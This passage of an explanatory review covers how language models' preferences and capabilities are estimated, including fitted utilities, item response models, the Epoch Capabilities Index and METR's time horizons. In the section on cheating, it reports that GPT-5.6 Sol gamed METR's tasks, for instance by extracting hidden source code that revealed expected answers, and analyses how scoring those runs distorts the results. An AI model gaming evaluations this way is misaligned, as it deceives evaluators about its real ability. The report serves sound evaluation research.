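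The strength of preference was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both A and B should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B and a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. When A and B were identical, nine of the 12 models favoured one position by more than 95 to 5 on average. Buchanan and Foster removed this position bias from most of their other tests by averaging over both orders.

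They then fitted a utility of the form

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and a positive $\beta$ means that the model avoids risk. This explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds, so a single utility function works well for simple choices with two numerical attributes. Every model avoided risk, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Offered a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen's utility function favours the second and Ministral's the first.

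Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of $\beta$, and its choices then closely matched the targets. The method can therefore recover a risk attitude that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### Estimates of what a user would pay

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's preferences and asked what that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. A shopping agent might need such estimates, but they do not show the model's own preferences.

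The audit compares two kinds of question. An item question asks for the most the user would pay for one item. A pair question gives two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. Suppose the model answers that a user would pay at most \$300 for a flight priced at \$220, and \$400 for one priced at \$360. The first flight leaves the user \$80 better off and the second \$40, so the second price would have to fall by \$40 to make the user indifferent. If the model instead answers that the second price would have to rise by \$20, its item answers favor the first flight and its pair answer favors the second.

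Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the utilities that best fitted all the average answers. They assumed only that paying a dollar more always lowers the user's utility by one dollar, not that any particular features of an item matter. All six models failed the test overall. Five failed it in each of nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. Qwen probably failed in fewer groups because its answers varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. It was not more consistent than the other models, since its errors for flights and hotels were the largest of any model.

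Even with the best-fitting utilities, the remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave detectably different values in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 13%. The inconsistency could therefore often be acceptable in an agent that only picks between two offers, but an agent that bids or negotiates needs the values themselves. The study did not compare the models with people, whose answers about what they would pay also depend on how the question is asked.

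### Do fitted utilities predict action?

In their main experiment, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The same seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language-model judges then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

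Several other comparisons checked whether the models could write better or worse on demand, and whether the judges would notice.

| Comparison | How often the first text won | 95% interval | Clear effect, of 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 |
| With or without a plea for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 |
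| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | not given |

The 8,400 pairs in the first comparison are enough to rule out an effect as large as that of a plea for effort, but not an effect of a few percentage points. No effect appeared when the gap between the two utilities was larger or when the models could reason before writing essays. Offering a highly ranked outcome produced no better writing than offering nothing, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 human lives.

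One explanation is that the utilities are artefacts of the question format. A forced choice makes the model rank the options, but that ranking may not affect what the model does when nobody asks it to choose. Similarly, a person can say which of two unfamiliar paintings is better without being willing to do anything to own the one they chose.

Alternatively, the utilities may be real but not act as incentives in these tasks. A model might favour an outcome when it has to choose between outcomes, yet write each essay as well as the instructions seem to demand. It might also not believe that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman cite some support for this explanation in work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

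The results count against the idea that the utilities are general-purpose goals. The plea for effort shows that the models could have written better essays. An agent that wanted the outcome, believed the offer and could easily write a better essay would have done so. The models wrote worse essays when the promised outcome was harmful, so a promised consequence can affect the writing. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping, so the worse writing may reflect that training rather than a utility.

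Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned in a questionnaire are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for how much effort a model puts into writing tasks, but they did not test actions that decide between outcomes, such as whom an agent helps first. A test could give an agent two equally easy ways to finish a job, each benefiting a different group, without asking which group it prefers. If the fitted utilities predicted the agent's choice, they would be more than an artefact of the questions.

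### Models with several named values

A single utility per option also doesn't show why an option was chosen. Cognitive scientists often build a utility from several named parts and estimate the weight on each. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies one such model, which Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain polite speech in people.

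The model describes a speaker who has to comment on someone's work, such as a cake, after privately rating it from one to five stars. The probability of remark $u$ given true rating $s$ is

$$P(u\mid s)\propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)]\big).$$

- *Informational utility*, $U_{\text{inf}}$, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating.
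- *Social utility*, $U_{\text{soc}}$, is the average rating that the listener infers, since a higher one is more pleasant to hear.
- *Presentational utility*, $U_{\text{pre}}$, measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance between informing and pleasing. The number $\phi$ describes that balance, from 0 for a speaker who seems only to want to please to 1 for one who seems only to want to inform.

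The weights $\omega$ are the values to be estimated, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. For an invented example with a one-star cake, leave out presentational utility and suppose a listener who hears "terrible", "not amazing" or "amazing" infers one star with probability 80%, 30% or 1%, and an average rating of 1.2, 2.3 or 4.8 stars. The weighted utilities are then:

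| Weight on informing / pleasing | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.50 | −2.72 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 2.92 |

As a speaker puts more weight on pleasing the listener, the best remark changes from blunt to evasive to false. An analyst can therefore estimate the speaker's weights from how often the speaker makes each remark at each rating.

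Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same kind of stories that Yoon and colleagues had given people, with eight possible remarks. They also asked the models whether each remark was literally true of each rating, because the calculation depends on what the words mean to the speaker. Telling the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good moved the weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals had moved them in people. This is a useful check because the researchers knew which goal they had set.

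Without any instructions about goals, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI presented themselves as more informative when they reasoned first. A small reasoning budget raised $\phi$ by 0.23 on average, and a larger budget had about the same effect. However, the Google and OpenAI comparisons each used two different models (GPT-4o and o4-mini for OpenAI), so the effect may not come from reasoning alone.

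The researchers also tracked the weights while training two open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method, and Qwen's weight on informing stayed higher than Llama's throughout.

The fitted weights predicted remarks in held-out data with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This is a weak test, because almost any sensible model should beat random weights. A harder test would compare the three values with other possible explanations. For example, a language model that simply tended toward cautious wording would often choose "not amazing", and the fit would attribute this to informing, pleasing or self-presentation because it includes no other values.

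## How is capability estimated from successes and failures?

Passes and fails on a coding task are evidence of ability because the task has a right answer, unlike a language model's choice between two good causes, which can only be evidence of a preference. But an agent that repairs two out of three programs has the same accuracy whether the faults were trivial or obscure. Item response models account for this by estimating each task's difficulty as well as each system's ability.

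### One agent and three items

An item is any question or task with a score. In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the chance that system $i$ succeeds on item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the item as the opponent. If ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by 2.7.

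The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j>0$ for each item:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big).$$

An item's discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply it separates weak systems from strong ones. As a system's ability rises from one unit below the item's difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of success rises from 27% to 73% if $a_j=1$, and from 12% to 88% if $a_j=2$.

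Suppose an agent attempts three items with discrimination 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 1. It gets the first two right and the third wrong. If the outcomes are independent once we know the agent's ability, the likelihood is

$$\sigma(\theta+1)\;\sigma(\theta)\;\big(1-\sigma(\theta-1)\big).$$

This is highest where the expected number of successes equals the actual number, 2. At $\theta=0.80$ the three chances of success are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 0.80. Its standard error is

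$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.12+0.21+0.25}}\approx 1.3.$$

If another agent shows the same pattern on items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, its accuracy is also 67%, but its estimated ability is 2.80, because only the gaps between ability and difficulty matter.

Three items are far too few to estimate ability precisely. The 95% interval for the first agent runs from about −1.8 to 3.4, so its chance of solving the middle item could be anywhere from 15% to 97%. If the agent had solved all three items, the likelihood would keep rising with $\theta$, and no finite estimate would exist. A prior solves that problem but also influences the answer. With a standard normal prior, the most probable ability is 0.93 after three successes and 0.30 after two.

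Which two items the agent solved makes no difference to its estimated ability in the one-parameter model, but it can matter a great deal in the two-parameter model. If the three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, an agent that solves the two easier ones has an estimated ability of 0.50, while one that solves the two harder ones has 1.91. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, states more generally that among models that depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers. Publishing only an average score therefore discards information unless the Rasch model holds.

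### Fitting items and abilities together

Nobody hands the analyst the difficulties, so the same data have to supply both. Suppose two agents attempt two items many times:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 73% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 27% |

The log-odds are 1 and 0 for A, and 0 and −1 for B. A's log-odds are 1 higher than B's on both items, so its ability is 1 unit higher. Item 2 is 1 unit harder than item 1 for both agents. If B had also solved item 2 half the time, A would be ahead on item 1 but level on item 2, and no one-parameter model would fit. This check is possible because an AI system can attempt the same item hundreds of times. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that it is rarely possible with people, who usually answer each question once.

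With more systems and only one attempt at each item, the analyst needs an iterative fit. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe one:

1. Start from a rough guess at the abilities, difficulties and discriminations.
2. Hold the items fixed and find the best ability for each system.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
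4. Rescale the results to the chosen origin and unit, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Because the model multiplies unknown discriminations by unknown abilities, the procedure can settle on an answer that is not the best one overall.

Step 4 is necessary because the data do not determine the scale. For any $m$ and any positive $s$, replacing

$$\theta_i\to\frac{\theta_i-m}{s},\qquad b_j\to\frac{b_j-m}{s},\qquad a_j\to s\,a_j$$

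leaves every probability unchanged. In the table, B's ability could be 0 or 10, as long as the other three numbers move with it. An analyst can fix the origin by setting the average difficulty to zero. In the one-parameter model the discrimination of 1 already sets the unit, while the two-parameter model needs a second convention. Ability is therefore like temperature in degrees Celsius. Differences have a meaning, but a system with ability 2 is not "twice as able" as one with ability 1.

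Systems also have to share items, directly or through other systems. If system A had attempted only one benchmark and system B only another, and no other systems linked the two, the analyst could raise B's ability and the difficulty of every item in B's benchmark by the same amount, however large, without changing the fit.

For some language models, a multiple-choice test can record the probability given to the correct option as well as whether the answer was right. Takayama and Shimizu fit both kinds of data in one statistical model. In their simulations, adding language models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding ones with binary answers. Adding noisier binary answers to an already precise sample could increase the error, because the method gave every observation equal weight. The method also assumes that both formats measure the same tendency.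 When they applied it to MMLU records from two leaderboards, the estimated abilities shifted systematically with the evaluation protocol.

### Several abilities and rotation

One number cannot describe an agent that beats its rival at mathematics and loses to it at coding. A multidimensional model gives each system a list of abilities and each item a list of weights:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik}-c_j\Big).$$

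This adds a further ambiguity. Suppose an agent has a coding ability of 2 and a mathematics ability of 0, and a pure coding item has weights of 1 and 0. The weighted sum of its abilities is 2. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees makes the first measure general level and the second measure how far mathematics exceeds coding. The agent's abilities become 1.41 and −1.41, the item's weights become 0.71 and −0.71, and the sum is still 2. Rotation preserves every such sum, so both sets of axes predict the same answers.

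The choice of axes affects the labels but not the predictions, so an analyst who names one axis "reasoning" has to justify that name with something other than the fit. One option is to decide in advance that certain items depend on only one ability. For example, requiring the coding item to have zero weight on the second axis rules out the rotated solution.

### Which item to give next

The quantity under the square root in the three-item example is the Fisher information, which measures how much a set of items can reveal about an ability. In the two-parameter model, one item contributes

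$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j),$$

and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. An item is most informative when the system has an even chance of solving it. To bring the standard error down to 0.3 with discriminations of 1, an analyst would need about 45 items at exactly the right difficulty, or about 246 items that were all 3 units too hard.

Adaptive testing uses this to ask fewer questions. As Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the analyst first estimates the item parameters from systems that have already answered the questions. A new system then gets one item at a time. After each answer, the program updates the ability estimate and picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. For the agent with an estimate of 0.80, the most informative next item with discrimination 1 would have a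 difficulty of 0.80. Success on that item would raise the estimate to 1.45, and failure would lower it to 0.22.

High discrimination is useful only when an item's difficulty is close to the system's ability. An item with discrimination 2 gives four times as much information as one with discrimination 1 about a system whose ability matches the item's difficulty, but about a third less if the system is two units away. The same trade-off applies to whole tests. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how questions of equal difficulty make a benchmark sensitive over a narrow range, while the same number of questions spread over a wide range of difficulties covers more systems with more noise.

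### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same model with whole benchmarks as items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which is another name for discrimination. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

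A benchmark score is a proportion, so the fit treats it as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of a score is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{mb}(1-\mu_{mb})}$, where $\mu_{mb}$ is the model's expected score on the benchmark and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points when the expected score is 50% and 4.4 points when it is 95%. A model qualifies for the index if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

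Epoch AI fixes the scale by first making the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to 1. It then stretches and shifts the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 one of 150. These two values are fixed, so they have no error bars, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above GPT-6 Astra's 169. On a benchmark of difficulty 169, those five points would raise the expected score from 50% to 74% if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, but only to 60% if it had WeirdML's. Both models should score above 99% on ARC-AGI itself, so it can hardly distinguish them.

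The scores now come from the Bayesian fit that Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch AI can use it to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. The estimated probability that Astra is more capable is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the assumptions of the fit. For example, Epoch AI changes scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting, because the beta distribution excludes values of exactly 1. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. With ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. The full fit weighs such a score against the model's other results, but the choice between 99.9% and 99% is still arbitrary.

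Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a single ECI value is meaningless without others to compare it with. A specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and developers can raise a model's score by training towards particular benchmarks. One overall number also hides differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in an earlier edition of the index. An index built from software benchmarks alone reversed the order, with Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167.

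According to the *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals. The objection is sound, because an analyst could stretch the top of the scale and change the curves to match, and the fit would be exactly as good. The Rasch model's intervals can be defended to some extent, because they follow from conditions that repeated sampling can test. One condition is that the harder of any two items is the same for all systems. The ECI does not meet this condition, since a model at 140 should do better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI.

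### METR's time horizon

METR avoids estimating difficulties from AI results by measuring how long each task takes skilled people. Its model of success is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta_i(\log_2 h_i-\log_2 t_j)\big),$$

where $t_j$ is the human time for task $j$ and $h_i$ is the agent's time horizon. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of the task's length is the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon is the ability. The horizon is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of two hours and $\beta_i=1$ should succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

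The slope $\beta_i$ varies by agent rather than by item, so the ranking of two agents can depend on the required success rate. Suppose a second agent has a four-hour horizon but a slope of 0.5. It reaches 80% success on 35-minute tasks, while the agent with the two-hour horizon reaches 80% on 46-minute tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, explains how METR estimated task lengths. People attempted the tasks with extra pay for speed or success, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful times of 30 minutes and two hours give a task length of one hour. Leaving out the people who failed or gave up probably makes some of the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

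METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the current estimates. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the suite contains few tasks the newest models fail, and in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) it called the suite nearly saturated. This matters because a task that an agent completes 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much Fisher information as one it completes half the time.

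A horizon of 16 hours means that the agent would fail half of its attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent works. The tasks test skills used in research and software engineering, so the horizon also doesn't show that the agent can do any job that takes a person two working days. The horizons alone don't establish how fast capability is growing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data with a Bayesian item response model and found that four growth curves fit equally well but lead to different forecasts. The horizon is forecast to reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the trend in ability is a straight line, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it is quadratic.

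### Measurement layouts

The time a human takes to complete a task combines everything that makes the task hard into one number. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) instead describes each task by several features and links each feature to a named capability. The resulting network is called a measurement layout.

Their first application was the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to find a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The features of a task were the reward's size, its distance, whether it lay to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. Leaving out noise and scaling constants, the layout has the form

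$$P(\text{success})\approx\sigma(N-d-k+Bx)\;\sigma(V-s).$$

$N$ is navigation ability, $d$ is the demand from distance, and $k$ is the extra demand if the reward is behind the agent. $B$ is the agent's bias towards one side and $x$ is the reward's sideways position. $V$ is visual ability and $s$ grows as the reward gets smaller. The layout multiplies the two factors because good navigation cannot make up for poor sight. An agent with a 90% chance of navigating correctly and a 10% chance of seeing the reward succeeds 9% of the time.

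A single failure could come from poor sight or poor navigation, but a varied set of tasks can separate the two. If an agent reaches large rewards at every distance but misses small ones even nearby, the problem is probably its sight. This works only if reward size and distance vary independently. If every distant reward were also small, the data could not distinguish the two causes.

Burden and colleagues fitted the layout separately to 68 competition entries, using 69 tasks. Average success ranged from 4% to 99%. Estimates of navigation and visual ability tended to rise together, but some agents in the middle of the range had noticeably different estimates for the two. Estimates for the weakest and strongest agents reached the ends of their scales, so the tasks could show only that these agents were too weak or too strong for them.

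Named features stop the axes from being rotated freely, because each capability has to account for the effect of its own features. They also let an analyst assess one system without data from others, and predict its success on a new task before any system has tried it. For instance, if an agent with $N=3$ and $V=1$ faces a reward straight ahead with $d=2$ and $s=0.5$, its predicted chance of success is σ(1) × σ(0.5), or about 45%. In an ordinary item response model, a new item's difficulty is unknown until some systems have attempted it.

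The method depends on the analyst's knowledge of the task. If an agent fails because of glare on the floor and the layout has no feature for glare, the analyst can only attribute the failures to noise or to a lack of one of the capabilities in the layout. Researchers can look for such mistakes by building synthetic agents and comparing each agent's inferred profile with its design. Burden and colleagues' second application used 30 synthetic agents and tasks on object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

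### Item response scaling laws

Ability estimates can also help forecast how a model will perform with more computing power. Traditional scaling laws first predict a model's training loss from the computing power used and then its benchmark score from the loss, with a separate fit for each model and benchmark. Truong, Tu and colleagues replace the loss with ability, which they found to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power $F$:

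$$\theta_i\approx u_i\log F+v_i,\qquad \text{score}\approx\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big).$$

Benchmark scores can rise more and more slowly even when ability grows steadily. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of ability, and the benchmark consists of the three items from the first example. If ability starts at 0, three such increases raise the expected score from 50% to 70%, then 85%, then 94%.

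The study covered 6,612 checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages of training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Recording a separate success rate for each checkpoint and question pair would take about 249 million numbers. The one-parameter model needs about 44,000, one for each checkpoint and one for each question. After calibration, adaptive testing gave scaling estimates at least comparable in accuracy to the traditional ones, and the researchers report that it used 99.9% fewer questions. That figure matches a passage that describes using 50 of the 37,682 questions, but the abstract describes 50 questions per benchmark, which would be a 98.7% reduction.

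Another part of the method replaces right-or-wrong answers with observed probabilities, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeed. In simulations, this calibrated the items reliably with as few as two test-takers, 30 to 60 times fewer than binary answers required. However, the simulated probabilities had errors with a standard deviation of only 0.01. An analyst estimating a 50% success rate by repeated sampling would need 2,500 attempts at each question to match that. The simulated data also followed the model exactly, which real answers may not.

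Difficulty also matters when a model can make several attempts. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a model with ability 0 solves an item of discrimination 1 and difficulty 0 on 50% of attempts, and an item of the same discrimination and difficulty 4 on 1.8%, an average of 26%. If both items had a success rate of 26%, the model would solve an average of 95% of them within ten attempts. With the actual difficulties, it solves about 58%. The researchers tested this use of difficulty on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 samples per question, and call the evidence preliminary.

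A calibrated ability estimate from one benchmark can also predict scores on another that the model has never attempted, provided both measure the same thing. The analyst has to test this assumption for each new benchmark.

### When more of a trait is not better

All of these models assume that more ability never hurts. That is not true of traits such as caution, because an agent can fail a task by taking too many risks or too few. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapt the two-parameter model to such traits, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band from $l$ to $u$, and

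$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(u-\theta)\big).$$

The first curve rises as the trait becomes strong enough, and the second falls as it becomes too strong. If $r$ is half the width of the band and $a$ is the item's basic discrimination, the model sets $a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$ and $A=\sigma(a'r)^{-2}$. The chance of success is then 100% at the centre of the band and close to 50% at its edges, whatever its width. If $u$ is infinite, no level of the trait is too high, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

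One example offers an agent a choice of \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, or a 1% chance of \$500. The average payoffs are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious agent takes the \$10, and a reckless one tries for the \$500. The band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With $a=1$, an agent with risk aversion −1 always succeeds, while one at 0 succeeds 90% of the time, one at 1 about 54%, and one at 2 about 17%.

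This curve creates an identification problem that ordinary ability tests do not have. An agent at −3 also succeeds about 54% of the time, so scores on any number of items with this band cannot distinguish it from an agent at 1. Items with a different band, such as 0 to 4, would distinguish them, because the agent at 1 would usually succeed and the agent at −3 would almost always fail. A log of which option the agent took would also distinguish them, because the reckless agent and the cautious one make different mistakes.

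Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: favouring red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric with seven levels to assign each item its band. The items were easy multiple-choice questions, so that failures would reflect the trait rather than a lack of ability. They pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other and found that the method could measure the shift. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

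## When are capability estimates wrong?

Suppose two models attempt different mixes of easy and hard tasks, with these results:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% |

B did better on both kinds of task but scored 27 points lower overall, because most of its tasks were hard. The gap is about four standard errors, and adding tasks in the same proportions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

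An item response model estimates difficulty and ability together, which corrects for the mix of tasks. The one-parameter model, fitted to these counts, puts B's ability 0.5 units above A's, with a standard error of about 0.5, so A could still be the better model. Most of the evidence comes from the hard tasks, and A attempted only 20 of them.

### Results missing by difficulty

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated this problem with known abilities and compared each estimated ranking with the true one. In one simulation, eight security products faced six types of attack, with a third of the results missing. A weak product faced only easy attacks and a strong one mostly hard attacks. The rank correlation between the simple averages and the true abilities was 0.81 in all 20 repetitions. It didn't vary because each attack had 500 trials, so almost all the error came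 from the mix of attacks each product faced. The two-parameter item response model recovered the correct order every time.

Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0% to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5 units, which gave 150 combinations. Each simulated data set had ten systems and ten tasks. The average correlation for simple averaging fell as low as 0.24 when the gaps depended on difficulty, but only to 0.77 when they were random. Random gaps still lower the correlation because a system missing 70% of its results has scores on only about three tasks, which may be unusually easy or hard by chance. With difficulty-related gaps, the average correlation for the item response model never fell below 0.993.

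Kang's test conditions favoured the item response model. He generated the data from the same two-parameter formula that he fitted, and recorded 100 attempts at each task a system faced, while many benchmarks record one. Every system attempted at least two tasks, and at least three systems attempted each task. Most importantly, whether a result was missing depended on the task's difficulty, not on how the attempt would have turned out. Kang warns that gaps that do depend on the outcome, called "missing not at random", may still bias the estimates.

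### Failures that leave no score

Suppose half of A's failed runs crash before the grader can score them. This doubles the odds of success among the visible runs, so A's log-odds rise by ln 2 = 0.69 on every task. In the one-parameter model, an extra 0.69 units of ability would have the same effect, so the model fits the visible results as well as before and no test of fit on those results can reveal the problem.

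In the example, A would now have 72 passes in 76 easy tasks and 6 in 13 hard ones, and the fitted model would put A ahead by about 0.2 units. The analyst can still see that 11 of A's runs have no score, and can repeat the fit under different assumptions about them. If all 11 count as failures, B leads by 0.5, and if all 11 count as passes, A leads by about 0.8. The analyst therefore has to find out why the runs have no score, because the ranking depends on the reason.

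Real evaluations produce such gaps. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reports that stronger models with larger reasoning budgets fail outright more often, because long reasoning leads to timeouts and cut-off answers. The resulting zeros and gaps can pull a model's average below that of a version that reasons less. The paper recommends item response scores partly because they can leave out unobserved answers. That is reasonable for image questions that a text-only model never received, but leaving out timeouts can hide failures, just as leaving out the crashes did. A timeout counts as a failure if the time limit is part of the task.

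### Cheating and the choice of scoring rule

Evaluators can also create gaps themselves by discarding runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

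| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

Each interval reflects the sampling error under one rule and does not include the uncertainty about which rule to use. The interval around 11.3 hours excludes both of the other estimates. More runs of the same kind would narrow each interval but would not make the three estimates agree.

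Counting cheating as failure measures the length of tasks the model completes without cheating. Counting it as success measures honest ability only if the model could have solved all of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs measures honest ability only if, among tasks of similar length, the model cheats as often on those it can solve as on those it can't. If the model cheats when it is stuck, that assumption is false, and discarding its runs hides failures just as the crashes did. Discarding runs also made the second interval so wide, because it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a capable model.

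METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. Removing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would provide better evidence than choosing between the rules.

### Many items and few models

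Even complete and correctly scored data can give poor estimates if few models took the test. We learn more about a model's ability from each extra item, but how much we learn about an item depends on how many models attempted it. School tests can have thousands of test-takers, whereas Batzner and colleagues fitted item response models to results from 69 language models on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test, and from 55 models on 350 items from JudgeBench.

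Suppose 55 models answer an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and their abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution. The standard error is about 0.30 for the difficulty and 0.36 for the discrimination. The 95% interval for the discrimination therefore runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, which covers both a nearly useless item and a very good one. Reducing that standard error to 0.1 would take about 700 models. Adding a thousand items would not reduce it, because the abilities are already known.

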